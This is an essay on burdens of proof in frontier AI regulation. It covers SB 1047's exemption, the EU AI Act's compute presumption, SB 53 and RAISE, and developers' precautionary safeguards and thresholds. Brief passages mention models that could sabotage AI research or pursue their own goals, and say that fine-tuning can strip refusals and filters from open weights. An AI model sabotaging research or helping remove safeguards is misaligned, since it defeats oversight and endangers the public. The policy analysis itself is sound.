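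People often prove that something is absent, despite the common objection that nobody can prove a negative. A search proves absence when it would almost certainly have found the thing had it been there. For example, a mechanic can show that a car has no spare tyre by opening the boot and looking in the few other places where one would fit.

Proving that a language model lacks a capability is hard because testers cannot try every possible prompt and may not know which ones matter. Regulators can make the task easier by stating the level of ability that counts. Raman and colleagues say a threshold for intolerable risk should not be so low that it covers any detectable increase in risk. A developer would then have to rule out substantial help with a weapon, which is far more feasible than ruling out help of any kind.

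Whether a developer can succeed also depends on the standard of proof. If the standard is certainty, the objection is correct and no developer can meet it. In practice, a developer would present a record showing that serious attempts to find the capability had failed, which some people who want to shift the burden prefer to call evidence rather than proof. A regulator could accept such a record for a model that is generally weak at biology.

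The argument that a negative can't be proved would be much harder to accept for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could not confidently place below CB-1, its lower biological threshold. The company may have been unable to prove the capability absent because the model has it, and the general difficulty of proving a negative has little to do with this case.

### California's short-lived exemption

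California's legislators tried to write a similar test into law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, aiming mainly at models trained with more than 10^26 operations, five times Model M's total. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required a developer to consider before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer would have had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for possible modifications after training.

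The hazardous capabilities included enabling someone to make a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model, but it could be one that appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring it out. A developer would therefore have needed an argument much like the inability argument for Model M.

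A developer that determined the capability was absent certified its reasons under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other safety duties. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), without that determination, a developer could still train the model, but it needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it failed again, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

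On 16 April, the California Legislature amended the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) to rename the determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to seek it. On 5 June, it replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. It also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This made the standard of proof easier to meet but left the burden with the developer.

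The exemption lasted only about two more weeks. An Assembly committee proposed removing it at a hearing on 18 June, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next version of the bill to 20 June. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) objects that developers would certify their own models, and do so before the models existed. It quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but could not train it until it had qualified. The committee also thought the exemption contradicted the rest of the bill, because if models above a certain level of compute are inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

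The Chamber's complaint misread the bill, since a developer without an exemption could train its model under safeguards and test it afterwards. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes a way to qualify for an exemption before training. The developer could argue that its model would be weaker than one that already had an exemption, or than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5. This route would not work for the most capable model in the world, but an advance exemption would be least wise for that model.

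The worry about self-certification was more serious, because a burden of persuasion means little if the developer only has to persuade itself. The threat of a perjury charge might deter lies, but it would not correct the mistakes of an engineer who was honest but overconfident. Under the April text, a developer that made an error in good faith still complied if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other duties.

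The committee also doubted that any developer could vouch for a model after others had modified it. Under its version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible until somebody else had used 3×10^25 operations to train the model further. But OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put this at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Changed behaviour does not always mean new ability, since a little training may only stop a model from refusing requests. Still, a safety margin measured in compute could miss modifications that need very little of it.

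The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to assess the model's risks and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers still needed tests that would give reasonable assurance against such a risk. But if the Attorney General sued over a release, the state would presumably have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, as plaintiffs normally must. The amendments therefore imposed duties on more developers but removed the clearest reward for proving that a capability was absent.

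Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that he thought it targeted the wrong systems. He warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. The exemption had been out of the bill for months by then, so the veto is little evidence of whether the exemption would have worked.

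### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

The Chamber of Commerce feared that developers would be unable to train frontier models at all. Other critics argue more generally that a duty to prove safety makes sense when people know what a safe product looks like and the regulator wants to check that a company has made one. If nobody knows how to show that an advanced model is safe, they argue, requiring proof amounts to a ban.

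Developers of weaker models can often meet this burden by showing that their model does no better than an older one that experts already consider harmless. For the strongest models, the effect of the requirement depends on what happens when a developer can't prove absence. Early versions of SB 1047 usually still allowed release with safeguards. Under a stricter rule that barred release without proof, Anthropic could not have released Mythos 5.1, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed CB-1.

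Some advocates accept this result. They say a developer that cannot show that a catastrophe is acceptably unlikely should wait until it can. They think the harm from a premature release could be vastly greater than the loss from getting a useful model a few years late. But waiting is less attractive if it lets a less careful developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction take the lead. The public may then face much the same danger and lose the benefits of the more careful developer's model.

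Wasil and colleagues avoid a complete ban by letting developers show that the overall risk is low, whatever the model can do. The developer of Mythos 5.1 could then concede that the model has the capability and argue that filters, account checks and monitoring keep the risk low. This option helps only companies that keep control of their models, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters and train away its refusals. A developer that publishes weights would have to argue mainly that the model lacks the capability. For an open-weight model as good at virology as Mythos 5.1, the critics are probably right that a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban.

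## The view that large training compute should count as evidence until rebutted

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, but the developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use. On this view, training compute above a set threshold is enough to presume that a model is highly capable, and the developer then bears the burden of showing that its model is an exception. European Union law includes a presumption of this kind.

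### Why start with compute

Training a large model takes months of planning because the developer has to reserve chips and pay for electricity. The EU's AI Act relies on this, reasoning that developers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold. A regulator can then require a developer to prepare tests and protect the model from theft during training. If these duties began only after a test had revealed a danger, the finished model might already have spent weeks on a poorly guarded server.

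Compute is also fairly easy to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend it partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. One way is to estimate it from chip use. Suppose Model M's developer ran 10,000 chips for 58 days, and each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second but was busy only 40% of the time. That is about 2×10^25 operations. Developers can also use a common rule of thumb, which is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns in training) for each token of training text. If M has 300 billion parameters and learned from 11 trillion tokens, the answer is again about 2×10^25. An inspector with the data-centre bills could catch a developer that reported a tenth of this.

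Test scores are easier to distort than compute figures. A developer that tests its model half-heartedly will get a reassuring result, but the amount of compute it used stays the same. A compute presumption therefore gives a developer that wants to avoid extra duties a reason to produce good evidence.

Advocates need compute to predict capability only well enough that letting developers contest the presumption takes less work than investigating every model. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but advocates can tolerate more mistakes because the consequences in the EU are fairly mild. According to the Commission, the developer of a model in the stricter class must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer whose model is wrongly classified therefore spends money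 and staff time, but classification alone doesn't take the model off the market.

### What the EU presumes

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. It can change this figure through secondary legislation, without amending the Act.

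The presumption is about how a model compares with other models, which is different from whether it has a particular dangerous capability. A model might match the best models at law, mathematics and programming but know almost no virology because its developer removed the subject from the training data. The presumption would then be correct, even though the model could not help anyone grow a virus.

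The more worrying case is a company rebutting the presumption for a model that may be dangerous. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, its lower biological threshold. Suppose another company releases an equally capable model in 2029, when the best models are far ahead of it. The company could truthfully show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, although a would-be attacker would get as much help from it as from Mythos 5.1. The Commission accepts that the standard will change, and writes in the guidelines that it has no fixed level of capabilities in mind. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem", because a model can lose its classification when better models appear, even if it remains just as dangerous.

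A reasonable defence of this design is that classification determines who must look for dangerous capabilities, and it makes sense to look hardest at the newest models, whose abilities nobody has seen before. Once the Commission has classified a model, the developer has to assess specific dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. But the defence assumes that society has dealt with the dangers of older models by the time they fall out of the class. If an older model could help a novice make a weapon and nobody had found a remedy, the arrival of a better model would be a poor reason to stop watching the older one.

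Hacker and colleagues also argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. In their reading, the risk must be significant, specific to those capabilities and able to spread through products that other companies build on the model. They suggest that a leading model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose such a risk. The Commission disagrees about guardrails, which affects what a developer can argue.

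### How a developer can rebut the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their training in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking compute in case further training takes the model over it.

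With its notice, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission asks for benchmark results to support this, and accepts forecasts if the model is unfinished. It strongly advises developers to include information about anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, how they chose the training data, and which tools the model will use.

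A developer can instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this argument. It reasons that somebody must keep assessing and reducing the risk, so the developer should remain obliged to do so. This seems right for a filter that the developer could later switch off. But it also leaves developers with very few grounds for the argument, and the guidelines give no example of a model for which it would succeed.

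The developer carries both parts of the burden of proof. The guidelines assign it the burden of "adducing evidence" against the presumption, which is a burden of production. The provision on the European Commission's *Article 52* page adds a burden of persuasion by requiring the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated if the developer "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. The developer should therefore expect to lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

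The standard of proof is less clear. The Commission will ask whether the developer has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than disproving it, but "manifestly" implies that the doubt must be obvious. A developer can probably win if its model is plainly behind the leaders, but will probably lose close cases. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer that used 1.1×10^25 operations has an easier task than one that used 10^27, even if their models have the same benchmark scores.

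The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a similar test. The Commission presumes that the largest online platforms are "gatekeepers", but in 2023 it accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were exceptions. Developers can therefore hope that rebuttal is possible despite the word "manifestly".

The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, so the developer can't delay them by submitting a weak case. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The developer may also see the Commission's file, except for other companies' secrets, and the Commission must give reasons for its decision.

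If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the original information proves seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This sensibly guards against a developer winning an exemption for a modest model and then greatly improving it.

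A developer in the EU knows what triggers the presumption and what kind of evidence might defeat it. Anthropic had far less guidance in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted its models without publishing what the company needed to prove. But the burdens were also very different. The EU has time for an orderly argument over classification partly because the model may remain on sale in the meantime.

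It is too early to say how strictly the Commission will apply the test. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), did not name any model it had designated or any rebuttal it had decided. Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its reasons for leaving a model off. Outsiders might therefore learn of a successful rebuttal only by noticing that a large model is missing from the list.

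The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's text of Article 52, current to 27 July 2026, marks no changes from that regulation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons for the amendments, which include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and bans on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. None of the recitals opens by mentioning the compute presumption.

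### Model M before the Commission

M's training compute of 2×10^25 FLOP is twice the EU threshold. Suppose its developer settles on this total in January, begins training in March and runs the sixty dangerous-capability tests in September. The developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that M will cross the threshold, so the notice is due in January. M has not been trained by then, so the notice cannot mention its sixty failures.

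The developer could instead submit a forecast by training a series of smaller models in the same way, measuring how their scores improve with compute, and extrapolating to M. The forecast relies on the same link between compute and capability as the presumption, so it will rarely show that M is weaker than its compute suggests. It could still show that M will be less capable than the best models if they used far more compute. For example, the developer might have a good case if the best models took 10^27 operations, fifty times M's total.

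Waiting for the September tests would be risky because Article 52 provides for arguments only "with" the notification. It gives developers a right to request reassessment after six months, but only for models the Commission has designated using its separate powers. M's developer could ask the Commission to look again, but it has no express right to a second review.

The sixty failures would also do little to help M's developer, because they concern one dangerous task and the Commission wants to know whether M matches the most advanced models. A developer with sixty failures and excellent scores on everything else would probably lose. If M had instead succeeded in all sixty attempts but scored poorly on general benchmarks, the developer could still argue that M lacked high-impact capabilities. Officials would then have to decide whether to designate M because of its potential impact.

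Suppose the developer also points out that M refuses to discuss viruses. This is a safeguard, so it does not count towards the rebuttal, but the developer can use it to meet its duty to reduce risk. That duty applies throughout the process, and the developer may release M if it meets it. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, M counts as having been in the stricter class from the date it met the conditions, not the date of the decision.

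If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, M leaves the class. The developer must return to the Commission if it later gives M enough training or new tools to substantially change the basis for that decision. Another company that modifies M normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 7×10^24 operations. As critics of California's SB 1047 pointed out, much less training can change how a model behaves, so a company could remove M's refusals and stay far below this limit.

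### Below the threshold, the Commission must make the case

If M's developer had stopped at 9×10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply. The Commission could still designate the model into the stricter class, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but it would first have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small reduction in compute can therefore move the burden of persuasion from the developer to the regulator, which gives a developer planning to use slightly more than 10^25 operations a reason to stay just below that number.

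Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. Compute is therefore one of several criteria, and the Commission can act against a small model if it has enough evidence.

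*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this could be. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its shape or a description of its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Scientists can use ESM3 to develop medicines, but Qureshi and colleagues worry that it could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

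This is only suggestive evidence of danger. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. A regulator that had to prove that ESM3 gives attackers significant help would need considerably more evidence.

ESM3 is also too small to trigger the presumption. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07×10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, apparently by mistake. Applying the six-operations rule to that parameter count and the 771 billion tokens they report gives only about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. Their figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. This matters because the small version is the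 one that anyone can download, and it may have used less than a thousandth of the threshold compute.

The Commission would have to establish that ESM3 is a general-purpose model before weighing its impact. Its guidelines suggest that such a model normally has more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give examples of models whose tasks are too narrow to qualify, including models of the weather and of physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

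The broader reading has some support. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of what a model might handle, which suggests that lawmakers had biological models in mind. A recital also treats models with at least a billion parameters and large amounts of training data as general. The Commission's guidelines allow that a model may exceptionally be general-purpose without meeting the usual criterion. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission could therefore try to designate ESM3 now, but its own guidelines would make that decision harder to defend.

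Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines, perhaps by dropping the language requirement. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. Amending the Act would be more reliable but would take much longer.

If the Commission designated ESM3, the developer's extra duties would begin when it learned of the decision. The burden of proof would then move to the developer. To seek reassessment, the developer would have to wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the designation, so repeating that ESM3 had used too little compute would not be enough.

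### Fixed rules in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses compute more simply. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the same developer. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A developer might dispute whether its model fits this description or used that much compute, but it cannot avoid the law's requirements by proving that the model is harmless or performs worse than a model half its size.

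New York has adopted the same definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments, effective 1 January 2027, that brought the act closer to California's law. The definition in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no exception for a large model that turns out to lack dangerous capabilities.

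The main duties in both states concern disclosure. Developers of frontier models have to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

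California's legislators knew how to write a rebuttable rule, because the same bill contains one for whistleblowers. If an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Legislators may have seen little need for a similar procedure for frontier models. A company that can afford to train such a model loses little by publishing a safety document, and a hearing over whether it had to could easily cost more than writing the document. The case for allowing rebuttal is stronger when the duties are heavy, for example if a large training run barred a company from releasing its model.

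A fixed rule also saves officials from judging a developer's benchmark results, which they may lack the expertise to do. But it means they cannot correct a mistake in an individual case. California instead plans to reconsider its definitions every year. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the Legislature, and it must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria give compute a considerable advantage over capability tests, which require a finished model and a lot of expert judgement.

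The more serious errors may involve models that the rule does not cover. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it could miss dangerous smaller models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which can miss them too. In SB 53, the Legislature found that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. SB 53 does not cover Model M, which has a fifth of the compute needed to qualify. If someone discovered next year that M could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, California's officials could not use SB 53 to apply the frontier-model rules to it, however good their evidence was.

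## The view that safeguards should apply whenever a capability cannot be ruled out

On this view, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may still release its model, but only with the safeguards the model would need if it had the capability. The developer bears the burden of persuasion, as it does under a duty to prove the capability absent. But it loses far less if it fails, because it can still release the model with extra safeguards instead of keeping it off the market. Nobody has to find that the capability exists, so the safeguards can apply while experts still disagree about the test results.

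### How the rule treats an open question

The developer keeps studying the model and can remove the safeguards if better evidence rules the capability out. If the evidence shows that the model has the capability, they are already in place. A false alarm still does some harm, mostly to biologists whose legitimate questions a filter blocks, but they can use the model for everything else.

Such a rule needs a standard for how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability. A developer that had to be certain would end up putting virology filters on a model that books restaurant tables. The safeguards also have to be strong enough to work if the model does have the capability. If Model M could guide a novice through making a virus, a filter that the novice could bypass in an afternoon would be of little use.

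M's developer could avoid a long dispute about the sixty failed attempts by running M on its own servers behind good filters. Publishing M's weights would be much harder to justify, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filters. For open-weight models, the rule therefore comes close to requiring developers to prove that the capability is absent. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's "High" threshold.

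### Claude Opus 4 and the trial that fell below the line

Anthropic was the first large developer to apply the rule to a prominent release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Since October 2024 the policy had also required an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Before that, the company had relied on tests it specified in advance. Under this requirement, a model could do badly on every test and still need stronger safeguards if the company couldn't explain why those results were reassuring.

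The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet. A second group could also use Opus 4, and a third could also use the smaller Sonnet 4, both with safeguards removed. Each group had only eight to ten people. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric, and the internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The uplift was about 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

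Anthropic estimated from its threat modelling that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but each group had so few people that a small change in the scores could have raised it above that threshold. For example, if the internet-only group had averaged 20%, the same Opus 4 score would have been an uplift of 3.15 times. The trial also measured written plans, which are a poor guide to what someone can do in a laboratory.

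Anthropic decided not to rely on the narrow pass and applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It could rule this out for Sonnet 4, which it released under the ordinary standard. The rule therefore gave different results for two models on the same day, which answers the worry that "cannot rule out" would cover every model.

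The new safeguards included classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. The classifiers covered a narrow set of topics, so most users would rarely notice them. The safeguards also included more than a hundred security controls to make the weights harder to steal. Opus 4 went on sale the same day.

### OpenAI and Google reach similar decisions

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway. It added one monitor to spot conversations about biology and a second, slower one to judge whether an answer was dangerous.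 When it launched GPT-5 the next month, it gave the same explanation for treating the reasoning version as High.

OpenAI extended this approach to hacking in February 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Cyber capability is easier to test than biological capability, so this case is some evidence that the difficulty of experimenting with viruses is not the only reason capabilities are hard to rule out.

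Google DeepMind builds some of the caution into its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. It runs "early warning" tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert for its first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was still unclear whether the model had reached the critical level itself, and Google released it to paying subscribers with additional safeguards. Setting an alert like this fixes in advance how much doubt is enough to require action, whereas Anthropic's affirmative case left more to judgement. Someone still has to judge how far below the critical level the alert should be.

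Once a company has treated one model as possibly dangerous, it has little reason to treat a more capable successor as safe. The safeguards on Opus 4 were provisional, but Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" them for models that cross CB-1, its lower biological threshold. A rule adopted because of doubt about one model can therefore determine how many later models are treated, even if nobody resolves that doubt.

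### Ruling out AI research

The same difficulty soon arose with a threshold unrelated to weapons, which Anthropic's policy called AI R&D-4. It covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The worry is that such models could speed up AI development so much that no one could manage the risks, or could sabotage the research they carry out.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out its ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of sixteen employees. None of them thought the model could do this with the supporting software available then or soon after, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software. In one test,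 experimental software more than doubled the score that the model achieved with the standard set-up.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted on 10 February that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A survey of sixteen Anthropic employees is weak evidence for such a consequential judgement, even though they probably knew the model better than anyone outside the company.

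When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. Each report had to meet the standard for a model that had crossed AI R&D-4, by identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic's compliance therefore no longer depended on how it read an ambiguous survey. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when the duty is to write a report, but it is much harder to apply when the duty is to build defences that do not yet exist.

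### Why Anthropic replaced its rule

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, partly because of the "zone of ambiguity" in its biology tests. Anthropic said it had applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, but that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it asked other companies or governments to act. This uncertainty was unlikely to persuade competitors and politicians who wanted evidence of danger.

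Anthropic's two other reasons were that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety regulation, and that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

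Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each threshold, it recommends that a frontier developer "make a strong argument" that the risk is low. Ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. This still puts the burden of persuasion on developers. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful developer that paused alone might let careless ones set the pace of AI development.

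Anthropic's new policy commits the company to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and it also has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment does not apply if nobody can tell who is ahead, so doubt about competitors allows development to continue, whereas the old policy treated doubt about a model as a reason for more safeguards.

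But the change varies between thresholds. Another threshold in the policy covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't need to find that they could do it, so the presumption is now part of the threshold's definition.

The company must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining its judgement of the risks and whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of the directors.

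Fortune (2026) described the rewrite as dropping a key safety pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing version 3.0, also thought Anthropic had abandoned important commitments and that outsiders would now have to trust its judgement. Anthropic now explains its decisions in more detail, which gives critics more to check. But a critic who finds a flaw in a risk report can no longer cite a clear rule that requires the company to stop.

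### The case for harder tests

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), the AI policy researcher Luca Righetti anticipated the zone of ambiguity. He argued that most tests then in use were too easy. Failing an easy test, such as a set of questions on laboratory methods, is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous. But if a model passes, sceptics can reasonably reply that answering questions is a long way from making a weapon. People then have to argue about what the result means just when they need to act.

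Righetti wanted developers to put more effort into tests so demanding that a pass would convince most sceptics. Researchers might, for example, see whether novices with a model's help can complete difficult but harmless laboratory work that novices without it cannot. Ideally, people would agree on what a pass meant before they knew which models would pass. Such tests would have helped Anthropic, which had enough evidence to add safeguards to its own models but not enough to persuade anyone else to do the same.

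Harder tests do not remove the zone of ambiguity, because a model that passes an easy test and fails a hard one has not been proven safe. A novice might fail to grow a virus in eight weeks but succeed in twenty. Hard tests are also slow, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial. Righetti's proposal therefore works best alongside provisional safeguards, which protect the public while the test runs. A clear pass could then justify measures that would be too burdensome to impose on the basis of doubt alone.

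### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's current AI research threshold concerns the pace of progress as well as what a single model can do. One way to meet it is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate that would occur without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without such help. If a combined measure of compute and efficiency normally multiplies by 9 in a year, double the rate would multiply it by 81, as two normal years would (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

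Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. AI progress is too vague to measure precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

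Outsiders could not check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

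Four days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as quoted by Zinner, states that the company has met the threshold. The company inferred this from its general pace of progress and its forecasts for later models, not from the performance of its existing models. The previous version, from 2 November, had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain. The system card and the amendment are compatible, since the first concerns a particular model and the second the company's overall progress.

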